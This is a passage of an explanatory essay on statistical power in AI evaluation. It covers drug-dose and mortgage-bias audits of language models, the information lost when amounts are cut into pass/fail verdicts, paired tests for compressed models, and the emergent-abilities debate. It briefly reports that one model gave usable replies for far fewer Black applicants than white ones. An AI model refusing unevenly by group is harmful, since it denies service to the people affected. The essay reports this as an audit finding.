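| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 248% |

Three tools had the same agreement score, but one tool's doses varied more than twice as much as another's. Gemini's doses agreed with the literature least often but varied about half as much as ChatGPT's. Agreement compares a dose with a reference, and variation compares a tool's doses with each other, so a tool that always gave the same wrong dose would score 0% on both.

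The agreement score also counts small and large errors the same way. In one reply, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for a 10-kilogram child, although the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. A dose of 790 mg would have counted as the same kind of disagreement.

These figures come from very few cases. Hambrick and colleagues call the study exploratory and ran no formal statistical tests. The percentages use the lowest dose as their base, so a single very low answer can inflate them. Claude sometimes declined to recommend a dose, and its variation figure excludes those replies. Even so, the table reasonably illustrates why someone responsible for doses would want both columns.

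The extra detail doesn't always reveal more. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% with white names. The verdict differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name, a gap consistent with chance (p = 0.83).

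The researchers also recorded a decision margin. A language model gives each possible next word a numerical score, called a logit, and the margin is the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny". The model approves whenever the margin is above zero, so the verdict shows only whether the margin is above zero, not its size. The margins could therefore have shown a slight bias against Black applicants that didn't change Gemma's verdicts, but they showed no meaningful difference between the two groups. Two other models gave the same result. Because the margin isn't a price, this result doesn't show whether the models would have quoted both groups the same interest rate.

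### A large null result

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against expecting hidden bias everywhere. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files were identical except for names that signalled race and gender. They rated a file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it against three others. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered four groups, three domains and three formats, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

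In the ratings, job applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, and borrowers with Black names scored 0.045 points higher. Taken alone, each difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, while the yes-or-no decisions show no such difference. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this could be a small advantage that only the finer scale picks up. But it failed the correction, and it nearly vanished when they turned on step-by-step reasoning in a small follow-up with two models. It also favours Black applicants, the opposite of the mortgage result.

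The null result is informative because the study could have detected a difference of about half a percentage point in hiring decisions, or 0.064 points in hiring ratings. Equivalence tests also ruled out hiring gaps as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the rankings of borrowers and patients were too imprecise to rule out gaps of that size.

The yes-or-no decision was about five times as sensitive as the rating when measured in standard deviations, which seems to contradict the case for recording more detail. The decision was probably more sensitive because a model usually made the same one about a file whatever the name on it. Decisions that rarely change have little random variation, so even a few extra rejections stand out. But if they rarely change because most files are far from the model's cutoff, a modest shift in its assessment of every file would also change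 few decisions.

Vohra and Ravikiran caught an error in their own work that shows how easily a careful audit can produce a false shift. Under one rewording of the rating prompt, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names averaged 3.43. But the test had paired the two groups of names with different applications, and those with Black names were already weaker by 0.43 points. On the same applications, the rewording made no detectable difference.

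In the other audit from September 2026, Nair and colleagues found large gaps in recent models. They asked for amounts, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran asked for ratings, decisions and rankings, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the Indian prompts also stated the user's identity outright, while the American ones only implied it through a name, and the average gap in rupees includes random variation. Nobody has yet asked the same models all of these questions about the same people.

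### Gaps that an amount misses

Measuring only the amount can also hide a disparity in the verdict. Hurtado and Sakong, in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, studied both human and automated lending. Minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank with the same loan officer, but the difference in cost was nearly zero, so a check of interest rates alone would have found almost no disparity. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost, so a lender that automates may need to monitor a different outcome than before.

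Bowen and colleagues found a similar pattern in prices. In a sample of 1,000 loans, real lenders charged Black borrowers about 15 basis points more on average, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value. When GPT-4 Turbo was told the borrowers' race, it quoted Black borrowers 43 basis points more after the same adjustment. All of the loans had been approved, so the sample has no information about who was turned away.

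*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, has the same limit and describes how a lender could exploit it by refusing a random subset of minority applicants and offering fair terms to the rest. The lender's prices would pass an audit even though it had discriminated against the applicants it refused.

The approval rate and the average interest rate can both miss a difference in treatment when a model refuses to answer. In the mortgage experiment, Claude 3 Opus gave a usable reply to nearly all prompts about white applicants but to only 74% of those about Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. Leaving more of one group's applications unprocessed treats that group differently, but neither measure includes the missing replies.

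### What each design can show about drift

Most of these studies compare groups of people at one time, but someone monitoring a deployed system needs to compare versions or dates. The same study designs can also be used for that, though their strengths differ.

| Design | What it can show about drift | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives a verdict and an amount (Bowen and colleagues) | Amounts moved while verdicts stayed the same, or the reverse | How much of the movement a cutoff would hide |
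| The evaluator calculates the verdict from the amount (Nair and colleagues; Tripathy and Buckmann) | What a particular cutoff hides in the same outputs | How the system would answer if asked for a verdict |
| The verdict and the amount come from different tasks (Sorokovikova and colleagues) | Whether drift appears in one task and not another | Whether the grading or the task explains the difference |
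| The system answers about the same cases in several formats (Vohra and Ravikiran; Lu and colleagues) | Whether a change depends on how one asks | Movement in a price or dose, unless one of the formats requests it |
| The evaluator repeats the same request (Hambrick and colleagues) | How large the noise floor is, in units such as milligrams | Drift, unless the evaluator returns to the same cases later |
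| The evaluator records only amounts (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*) | Changes in price for those who get an offer | Changes in who gets an offer |

Bowen and colleagues repeated the main test of their mortgage experiment in July 2024, three months after the first run. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the rate gap from 35.2 to 44.0 basis points, and both changes were several times their standard errors. Here the drift was at least as clear in the verdicts as in the amounts, but one repeat of one test can't establish how often that happens. A better estimate would need many updates, each tested on the same cases before and after, with verdicts calculated from the recorded amounts and enough repeated runs to measure the noise.

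## How many more cases a verdict-only test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting the loan agent's 0.4-point rise, an evaluator who has the rates needs about 63 quotes from each version. An evaluator who has only the verdicts at the 12% cap needs about 815. Most of the difference comes from the position of the cap, because a cutoff in the middle of the quotes would require only 97 verdicts per version.

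### The relative efficiency of a verdict

A test detects a shift if the shift is large compared with its standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample estimate and the true value. Suppose the evaluator draws n quotes from each version, and the update raises every quote by a small amount δ. If the quotes have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). Dividing the shift by its standard error and squaring the result gives the strength of the evidence:

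rates: nδ² ÷ 2σ²

With verdicts, the shift appears as a change in the failing share of about δ × φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is again the height of the standard bell curve at a cutoff z standard deviations from the average. If a share p of the quotes fails, one verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), and the difference between the two failing shares has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The strength of the evidence is then:

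verdicts: nδ²φ(z)² ÷ 2σ²p(1 − p)

Dividing the expression for verdicts by the one for rates cancels n, δ and σ:

relative efficiency = φ(z)² ÷ p(1 − p)

*Relative efficiency* is the share of the statistical information in the continuous data that remains after grouping into categories. An efficiency of 50% means the evaluator needs twice as many verdicts as rates.

| Distance from average to cutoff (standard deviations) | Share beyond the cutoff | Relative efficiency | Verdicts that match 100 rates |
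|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | 763 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 5% | about 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

For a normal distribution, the best cutoff is at the average, and even that loses 36% of the information. Safety limits lose much more because people set them where few outputs should fall. Moving the cutoff out to 2.5 standard deviations reduces the noise in the failing share, cutting its variance, p(1 − p), by a factor of about 40, but it cuts the squared signal, φ(z)², by a factor of about 500. Blood tests in drug trials have the same problem. *Optimising adverse event analysis in clinical trials when dichotomising continuous harm outcomes* (Cornelius and Sauzet, 2024) describes reference values as the usual cutoffs, and these also tend to lie towards the ends of the distribution.

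Recording more detail about the failures hardly helps, because nearly all the information about a shift is in the passing quotes, which nobody had a reason to look at. Suppose the lender's log keeps the exact rate of every quote above 12% but records only "pass" for the rest. For a small shift in the average, the efficiency rises from 4.98% to 5.03%. If the log instead keeps the exact rates of the passing quotes and records only "fail" for the others, the efficiency is 99.9%.

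### The loan agent at 80% power

The formula for efficiency assumes a very small shift. For a shift of a particular size, one can calculate the number of cases directly. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Squaring the unrounded total gives 7.85, and the number of cases needed from each version is:

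n = 7.85 × (variance before + variance after) ÷ (difference)²

For the rates, each variance is 0.8², or 0.64. For verdicts, it is p(1 − p).

| What the evaluator has | Before | After | Sum of variances | Difference | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | 10.0% average | 10.4% average | 1.28 | 0.4 | 63 |
| Verdicts, cutoff at 10.2% | 40.1% above | 59.9% above | 0.4805 | 0.1974 | 97 |
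| Verdicts, cutoff at 12% | 0.62% above | 2.28% above | 0.0284 | 0.01654 | 815 |

Using only verdicts against the 12% cap therefore takes 13 times as many cases as using the rates themselves. This factor lies between the 20 and 8 that the efficiency formula gives for cutoffs 2.5 and 2 standard deviations from the average, because the update moves the average from the first distance to the second. The factor rises to 16 for a smaller shift of 0.2 points, which the evaluator would need about 250 rates or almost 4,000 verdicts per version to detect.

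If anything, 815 is too low. It relies on a normal approximation, but 815 quotes from each version would contain only about 5 failures before the update and 19 after it. A standard correction for such small counts raises the requirement to about 930.

With 100 quotes per version, comparing the averages has a 94% chance of detecting the shift. With the same number of verdicts, an exact test would need at least six failures from the new version against none from the old to reach significance at the 5% level. That would happen less than 2% of the time. Even by the more generous approximation, a test on verdicts would need about 1,300 per version to have the same 94% chance of detecting the shift.

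### Results from psychology and medicine

The best-known estimates of this loss come from papers that mostly split a predictor into two categories, but the arithmetic is closely related. According to MacCallum and colleagues, splitting one of two normally distributed variables multiplies their correlation by h/√(pq), where h is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff and p and q are the shares of cases on either side. The square of that factor is the relative efficiency above.

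| Source | What is cut | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | One of two correlated variables, at its mean | Like discarding 38% of cases |
| Cohen | Both variables, at their means | Like discarding 60% of cases |
| MacCallum and colleagues | The predictor, at its median | Power falls from 0.84 to 0.63, as if 50 cases had become 32 |
| MacCallum and colleagues | The predictor and the outcome | Power falls from 0.84 to 0.45 |
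| Altman and Royston | The predictor, at its median | Like discarding a third of the data |

The 38%, the 36% implied by 32 cases out of 50, and the "third" all estimate the same loss. They differ because of rounding and slightly different assumptions. All of them are for a cutoff in the middle of the distribution, so they don't apply to a safety limit. An evaluator who expects to lose a third of her data at the 12% cap will collect far too few cases, because she will lose about 95%.

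The losses from cutting both variables apply when an analyst splits applicants into high and low credit scores and then compares pass rates, but not when comparing two versions, since "old" and "new" are already categories. For the case where both are cut, MacCallum and colleagues correct an error in Cohen's paper. He assumed that cutting both variables at their means multiplies the correlation by 0.798 twice, but a correlation of r becomes 2 arcsin(r)/π. For a correlation of 0.40 the difference is trivial (0.26 instead of 0.25), though it grows for stronger correlations.

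A cutoff sometimes makes a result look stronger, and people can mistake this for a reduction in noise. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.30. In 2,430 of them, splitting the predictor at its median increased the sample correlation by chance. With 300 cases per sample, this happened 434 times. Altman and Royston warn against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value, because this exaggerates the effect and often finds one that isn't real. An evaluator who picks the limit after seeing both versions' outputs runs the same risk.

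Senn (2003) argues that measured blood pressure predicts strokes, kidney damage and heart disease better than a blood pressure category does. Trialists often defend a cutoff as clinically relevant, but he replies that blood pressure is itself only a stand-in for these outcomes, which are what matter.

Researchers who use binary outcomes could in principle make up for the lost information by collecting more cases, but on average they seem not to collect enough. Erik van Zwet's *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* summarises his study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. The 14,211 trials with a binary outcome had more participants on average than the 7,224 with a numerical one, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results.

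To compare standard errors across the two kinds of trial on a common scale, one can convert each pass rate into the number of standard deviations between the average and the cutoff. The loan agent's pass rates of 99.4% and 97.7% become 2.5 and 2.0, so its average interest rate shifted by 0.5 standard deviations. This conversion assumes that the underlying measurement, perhaps after a transformation such as taking logarithms, is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

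The study compares different trials of different treatments, so it can't isolate the effect of dichotomization on any one of them. Some binary outcomes, such as death, also aren't simplified from a finer measurement. The study is still good evidence that larger samples don't automatically make up for the loss. An evaluation of an AI system can have the same problem if its designer picks a round number like 500 cases without considering how rare the failures are.

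### Running both versions on the same cases

The calculations so far treat the two batches of quotes as separate samples. An evaluator can usually get a more precise comparison by sending the same applications to both versions of the software. Much of the spread in interest rates comes from differences between applicants, and subtracting one version's quote from the other's for each application removes that part of the spread.

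The variance of the difference between the two versions' quotes on the same application is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the quotes. With a correlation of 0.8, this is one-fifth of the variance for separate samples, and the number of applications needed falls from 63 to 13. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few cases raises the number to about 15.

Pairing helps much less with verdicts at the 12% cap. With the same correlation of 0.8, the evaluator would still need about 600 applications. Even if there were no noise and the update raised every quote by exactly 0.4 points, so that the rates showed the rise in the first application, only about 17 applications in 1,000 would change from pass to fail. A two-sided test needs at least six such changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance, so she would need about 480 applications to have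 an 80% chance of seeing six.

When both outcomes are common, pairing helps verdicts too. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses pairing to test whether compressing a language model has made it less accurate. It applies a version of McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the questions on which the original and compressed models' verdicts differ. Let b be the number of questions that only the original gets right, and c the number that only the compressed model gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one, so the test gives the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least b times in b + c tosses.

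In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues stored some of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's intermediate results at lower precision. Its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points across 25,282 questions. The compressed model missed 1,241 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 1,042 that the original had missed. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.44 points, so the drop is only 1.8 standard errors. Comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error to 0.19 points, which makes the drop more than four standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

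The saving depends on how often the verdicts flip. At 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, the number of questions needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × flip rate ÷ (drop in accuracy)²

This gives about 7,850 questions for a drop of one percentage point and a flip rate of 10%, which is typical of compressed models. If only 2% of verdicts flip, 1,570 questions are enough. Testing each model on a separate sample would take about 39,000 questions per model if both are about 50% accurate. The number of questions needed to detect a one-point drop therefore depends on the flip rate, which an evaluator can estimate from a small pilot.

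The share of verdicts that flip is a poor measure of harm when used alone. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original Llama model with the same settings, small rounding differences in the computation flipped 1.3% of its verdicts. Changes to the hardware or software that should make no difference flipped up to 2.8%. Two compressed versions of the model had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first showed no loss of accuracy and the second was the version whose accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Dutta and colleagues were right that stable accuracy can hide many changed answers, but we need to know the direction of the changes to tell whether the model got worse.

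Since only flips count, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 whose verdict never changed. The remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that one compressed version caused. The lender's evaluator could choose applications that the old version priced just under 12%. The verdict test would then need far fewer cases, but its pass rate would no longer represent ordinary applicants, and it couldn't detect changes in quotes far below the cap.

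An evaluator who sends 100 applications ten times each has 100 cases, not 1,000. Kübler and colleagues recommend averaging the repeats for each case before testing. They give the extreme example of a model that always repeats its answers. Each rerun increases b and c without adding information, so a test that counts reruns as new cases will eventually find a significant difference between almost any two models.

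Once a case has an average, or any other continuous score, McNemar's test no longer fits. Kübler and colleagues replace it with a permutation test, which works as follows:

1. For each case, subtract one version's score from the other's, and average the differences.
2. Flip the sign of each difference at random, as if someone had swapped the labels "old" and "new" for that case, and average again.
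3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random averages at least as large as the real one, with one added to both the count and the total.

On right-or-wrong scores, this gives almost the same p-values as McNemar's test (0.219 and 0.220 in one simulated example), so an evaluator can use it for both.

They also tested the effect of applying a cutoff to a continuous score before comparing models. Two compressed versions of the Llama model answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score measured how closely the wording of each answer overlapped with the nearest correct answer. They compared the models using the full scores, the scores cut at 0.5, and a count of which model scored higher on each question.

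| Compressed version | Average score (original: 59.2%) | p-value, full scores | p-value, cut at 0.5 | p-value, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 55.3% | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 8-bit weights | 58.2% | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

With 100,000 permutations, 0.00001 is the lowest p-value the test can give, so the evidence against the 4-bit version may be stronger than the table shows. Converting the p-values to standard errors suggests that, roughly, the test with the cutoff would need about three times as many questions to match the test on full scores for the 8-bit version, and at least six times as many for the 4-bit one. These are single results on one set of questions, and overlap with a reference answer is closer to a judge score than to a dose or a price. But the cutoff of 0.5 was near the average score, where the factor would be only about 1.6 if scores followed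 a normal curve, so real scores may require more extra cases than the theoretical best case suggests.

Counting wins and losses worked almost as well as using the full scores for the 8-bit version, but much worse for the 4-bit one. Counting treats a win by 0.01 the same as a win by 0.8, so it does worst compared with the full scores when much of the evidence comes from a few large drops.

The choice of test matters little when a difference is large enough. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), which surveyed the same people about two settings, compared an analysis of its full rating scale with one that counted only top ratings. The paper explains why the full scale is more informative, but the effect was so large that both tests had ample power.

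### When a verdict test needs fewer cases

The efficiency figures above assume a normal curve, for which comparing averages is the best way to detect a shift. With heavier tails, a few extreme values make the average noisy, while a verdict-only test counts each one as a single case, however extreme. In general, the efficiency of verdicts relative to averages is σ²f(c)² ÷ [p(1 − p)], where f(c) is the density at the cutoff. This can exceed 1, in which case the verdict-only test needs fewer cases than a comparison of averages.

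A rank test often handles heavy tails better than a cutoff. It sorts the outputs from both versions together and checks whether one version's tend to rank higher, so an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest. The most common is the Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon test. The table compares it with verdicts for two heavy-tailed distributions. The double exponential has a sharp peak, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has even more extreme values. Each number is the efficiency relative to a comparison of averages, so 2.00 means the test needs half as many cases.

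| Distribution | Verdicts, cutoff at the median | Rank test | Verdicts, cutoff 2.5 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 1.90 | 0.01 |
| Double exponential | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.03 |

A cutoff at the median is more efficient than the average in both heavy-tailed cases, and for the double exponential it is also more efficient than the rank test. So the objection is valid, but it doesn't apply to safety limits, because heavy tails make a cutoff far from the average even less efficient than it is under a normal curve. The rank test is only about 5% less efficient than the average when the data are normal, so the loan evaluator could use it to guard against heavy tails with 66 quotes per version instead of 63.

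Errors in the data are a more common reason for caution with averages. Suppose one of the updated agent's 63 quotes loses its decimal point, so the log shows 104% instead of 10.4%. The average rises by another 1.5 points, but the standard deviation jumps from 0.8 to nearly 12, and the difference between the versions is no longer significant. The same error adds only one failure to a pass rate and barely changes the result of a rank test. If the agent really did quote 104%, that is a serious fault, and the evaluator should report it separately because a robust test could hide it.

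A verdict-only test can also need fewer cases than a test of the average when an update changes the spread of the amounts but not their average. A commenter on Van Zwet's post gives the example of two groups whose averages differ by 0.001, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With a cutoff at −0.5, about 31% of one group and 40% of the other fall below it, and 443 cases per group are enough to detect that difference. Detecting the difference in averages would take 39 million. Van Zwet notes that dedicated tests exist for a change in spread.

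Detecting the earlier update that widened the loan agent's standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.0 still takes about 815 verdicts per version, but comparing the standard deviations directly takes about 160 quotes. That calculation depends on the normal curve more than a comparison of averages does, so real data would call for a test of spread that is less sensitive to the shape of the distribution, such as a comparison of typical distances from the median. An evaluator who kept the rates can run both tests if she plans for both in advance.

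Some changes affect only one category. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) simulated drug trials whose outcomes had several ordered grades. Merging the grades into two usually lowered statistical power a lot. But when a treatment made the worst outcome rarer and every other outcome slightly more common, counting only the worst outcome had the highest power. According to the paper, nobody could have predicted which cutoff would be best. In AI evaluation, the best cutoff is sometimes predictable. If an update adds a rule that blocks doses above a maximum, counting the doses above it is the natural way to test whether the rule works, though the count doesn't show what happened to the other doses.

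Rare failures can also be an advantage when an evaluator tests many limits at once. Suppose she checks 20 limits and requires a p-value below 0.25% for each, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. If 15 of the limits produced five failures or fewer across both versions, even the most lopsided split would give a p-value of about 6%. Those 15 tests can't cause a false alarm, so she can leave them out of the correction and require only 1% for the other five. This can give verdicts more power than continuous data with the usual correction. However, the gain comes from giving up on the 15 limits where failures are rare, so a drift in the amounts under those limits would go unnoticed.

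An evaluator may care about the pass rate itself because a regulator or a contract limits failures. She can still use the amounts to estimate it. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes a method for drug trials that keeps the definition of a "responder" but uses the measurements behind it, with a gain in power equivalent to increasing the sample by more than 30%. The gain can be larger when the limit is in the tail of the distribution. If the loan agent's quotes are normally distributed, she can calculate each version's share of failing quotes from its average and standard deviation, and about 290 quotes per version are enough to detect the rise from 0.6% to 2.3%. But this estimate depends on the shape of the distribution beyond 12%, where she has almost no quotes to check it against.

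## How a cutoff distorts trends, gaps and incentives

A big enough sample can make up for the statistical power lost to a cutoff, but if the answer depends on where the cutoff is, extra verdicts only make a misleading answer more precise. This problem especially affects comparisons of trends between groups, such as whether an update has narrowed the gap between two kinds of borrower.

### Percent proficient and the gap between groups

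Ho's 2008 critique of American school policy concerned a pass rate, the percentage of pupils who score above a "proficient" cutoff. *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) had already explained how a cutoff distorts trends. Most pupils score near the middle of the range, so if every score rises at a steady pace, the percentage above the cutoff climbs slowly at first, then quickly as the middle group passes it, then slowly again. The speed of the trend depends on where the cutoff is, even though the pupils improve at the same rate throughout.

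The effect on gaps is worse. Suppose two groups of pupils have normally distributed scores with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart. Both groups then improve by 0.3 standard deviations, so the real gap doesn't change.

| Cutoff, relative to the higher group's starting average | Higher group passing | Lower group passing | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% → 90.3% | 69.1% → 78.8% | 15.0 → 11.5 points |
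| 0.1 standard deviations below | 54.0% → 65.5% | 34.5% → 46.0% | 19.5 → 19.5 points |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% → 24.2% | 6.7% → 11.5% | 9.2 → 12.7 points |

With the low cutoff, most of the higher group had already passed, so its improvement moved few pupils across. The lower group had more pupils close to the cutoff, so it appears to catch up. With the high cutoff, the higher group had more pupils close to it, so the lower group appears to fall behind.

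With 1,000 pupils per group in each year, the apparent narrowing of 3.5 points is only 1.4 standard errors, so a careful analyst would probably ignore it. With 10,000 per group, it is 4.5 standard errors, and an analyst using the high cutoff would have equally strong evidence that the gap had widened.

Ho credits the statistician Paul Holland with showing in 2002 how easily such gap trends change sign, and found that simple trends can change sign too. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test, reports the share of pupils above three cutoffs, called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Between 2003 and 2005, the share in fourth-grade reading in Arizona rose by 1 point or fell by 2, depending on the cutoff. In Connecticut it fell by between 1 and 5 points. A uniform shift in scores would move the share above every cutoff in the same direction, so unless Arizona's result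 reflects sampling error, the shape of its score distribution must have changed.

An audit of lending decisions has the same weakness. A model that becomes stricter with everyone can widen or narrow the approval gap between two groups even if it treats them the same relative to each other as before. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their mortgage test after three months, the approval gap had grown by 5 points. The gap in interest rates had also grown, so a general change in strictness is a less likely explanation.

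If both distributions are normal with the same spread, you can convert the pass rates into distances from the cutoff, as with the loan agent's, and get the real gap of 0.5 standard deviations both times.

Ho prefers a measure that needs no cutoff, the probability that a randomly chosen score from one group or year is higher than one from another. For the two groups above, it is 63.8% before and after the improvement. It also stays the same under any rescaling of the test that preserves the order of the scores, whereas some of these rescalings can reverse which of two averages is higher. This matters for judge scores because their scale is arbitrary. For an interest rate, the difference in averages is more useful because it measures what the change costs the borrower.

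### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the data

If the result depends on the cutoff, someone who picks the cutoff after seeing the data can pick the result, even without meaning to. Cancer researchers did this for years when they tested whether the level of some substance in a tumour predicts survival. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, describes the usual procedure:

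1. Take each observed value in turn as a cutoff, and divide the patients into those above and below it.
2. Test whether the two groups differ in survival.
3. Call the cutoff with the smallest p-value "optimal", and report that p-value.

Each extra cutoff someone tries makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. Neighbouring cutoffs sort most cases the same way, so trying 50 of them raises the risk of a false positive less than running 50 separate experiments would, but the risk is still high. If two large samples come from the same distribution and someone tries every cutoff in the middle 80% of the data, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 49%, by a standard approximation. Guidance from Vanderbilt University Medical Center warns that when the smallest p-value is 0.05, the true false-positive rate can easily exceed 53%.

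The search also exaggerates the size of the effect, even when there is a real difference. The selected cutoff is usually one where random variation happened to push the groups apart, so the estimate there includes that variation.

*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* shows the problem in data from real patients. The study found no link between a gene's activity and survival from a brain cancer when it used the measured activity directly. It then searched for the best cutoff in three sets of patients. The hazard ratio below compares the death rate of patients above the cutoff with that of patients below it.

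| Patients | Position of the "best" cutoff | Hazard ratio | p-value | p-value corrected for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGGA-693 | About the median | 1.83 | 0.0041 | 0.094 |
| CGGA-325 | 67th percentile | 1.79 | 0.0295 | 0.498 |
| TCGA | 25th percentile | 0.71 | 0.0825 | 0.700 |

The cutoffs differ, and in the third set high activity appears to protect patients, even though the first two rows look like a replicated discovery.

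Correcting the p-value deals with the false alarms, but the hazard ratio of 1.83 is still just as inflated. An evaluator who must choose a cutoff from data can do so on half of her cases and measure the difference on the other half.

Fixing the cutoff in advance is simpler. *Categorising continuous variables*, by Altman (1991), accepts splits at the median or into groups of equal size, because researchers can specify such rules without examining the data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, by Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012), explains the REMARK guidelines for tumour studies, which require researchers to describe how they chose any cutoff.

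Prespecifying a cutoff stops testers from hunting for one that gives the result they want, but the cutoff's other problems remain. A lender who writes the 12% cap into the test plan still needs 13 times as many quotes as one who compares the rates, and still can't see rates change below the cap. A trend in the gap between two groups will still depend on the choice of 12%. The plan also has to cover choices that act like cutoffs, such as whether a judge's score of 0.5 counts as a pass. Reporting the result at several prespecified cutoffs at least lets readers see how much the choice matters.

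### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In a well-known dispute about language models, researchers disagreed over whether scoring had created apparent jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On many tests, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

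In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the steep rise often came from the metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
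|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The average number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the improvement in each digit, but the share of answers that earn full credit barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test increases the contrast, because a model with a 0.2% success rate will most likely score zero on 100 problems and appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits aren't independent, but the simple model that treats them as independent matched the published curves fairly well.

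"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability as models get larger can result from the choice of metric. On multiplication and addition by the GPT-3 family, counting wrong digits instead of exact matches in the same answers turned the jump into a smooth improvement. With exact matching but many more problems, the small models turned out to be better than chance. The paper also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact matching and one that gave a multiple-choice answer full credit or none.

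Of Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, the one most like the loan agent's cap used networks that compress and rebuild images. The networks' errors shrank gradually as the networks got bigger. The researchers deliberately made the ability to rebuild images seem to appear abruptly by counting only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

They said this explained some claimed emergent abilities but did not rule out others. Later work found cases it doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of twelve tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, then began to rise. On the two multiple-choice exams among the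 four, the turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability assigned to the right answer.

They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options. It showed the turning point too, but it had been improving before then. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. They found a threshold at which improvement starts and then continues gradually. That is a weaker claim than a sudden jump, but it still means that one can't extrapolate from the models above the threshold.

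Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give a reason both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point, and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that mostly hadn't. The share of runs in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size. But researchers usually train one model of each size, so their curve jumps whenever one model lands in the unsuccessful cluster and the next larger model lands in the successful one.

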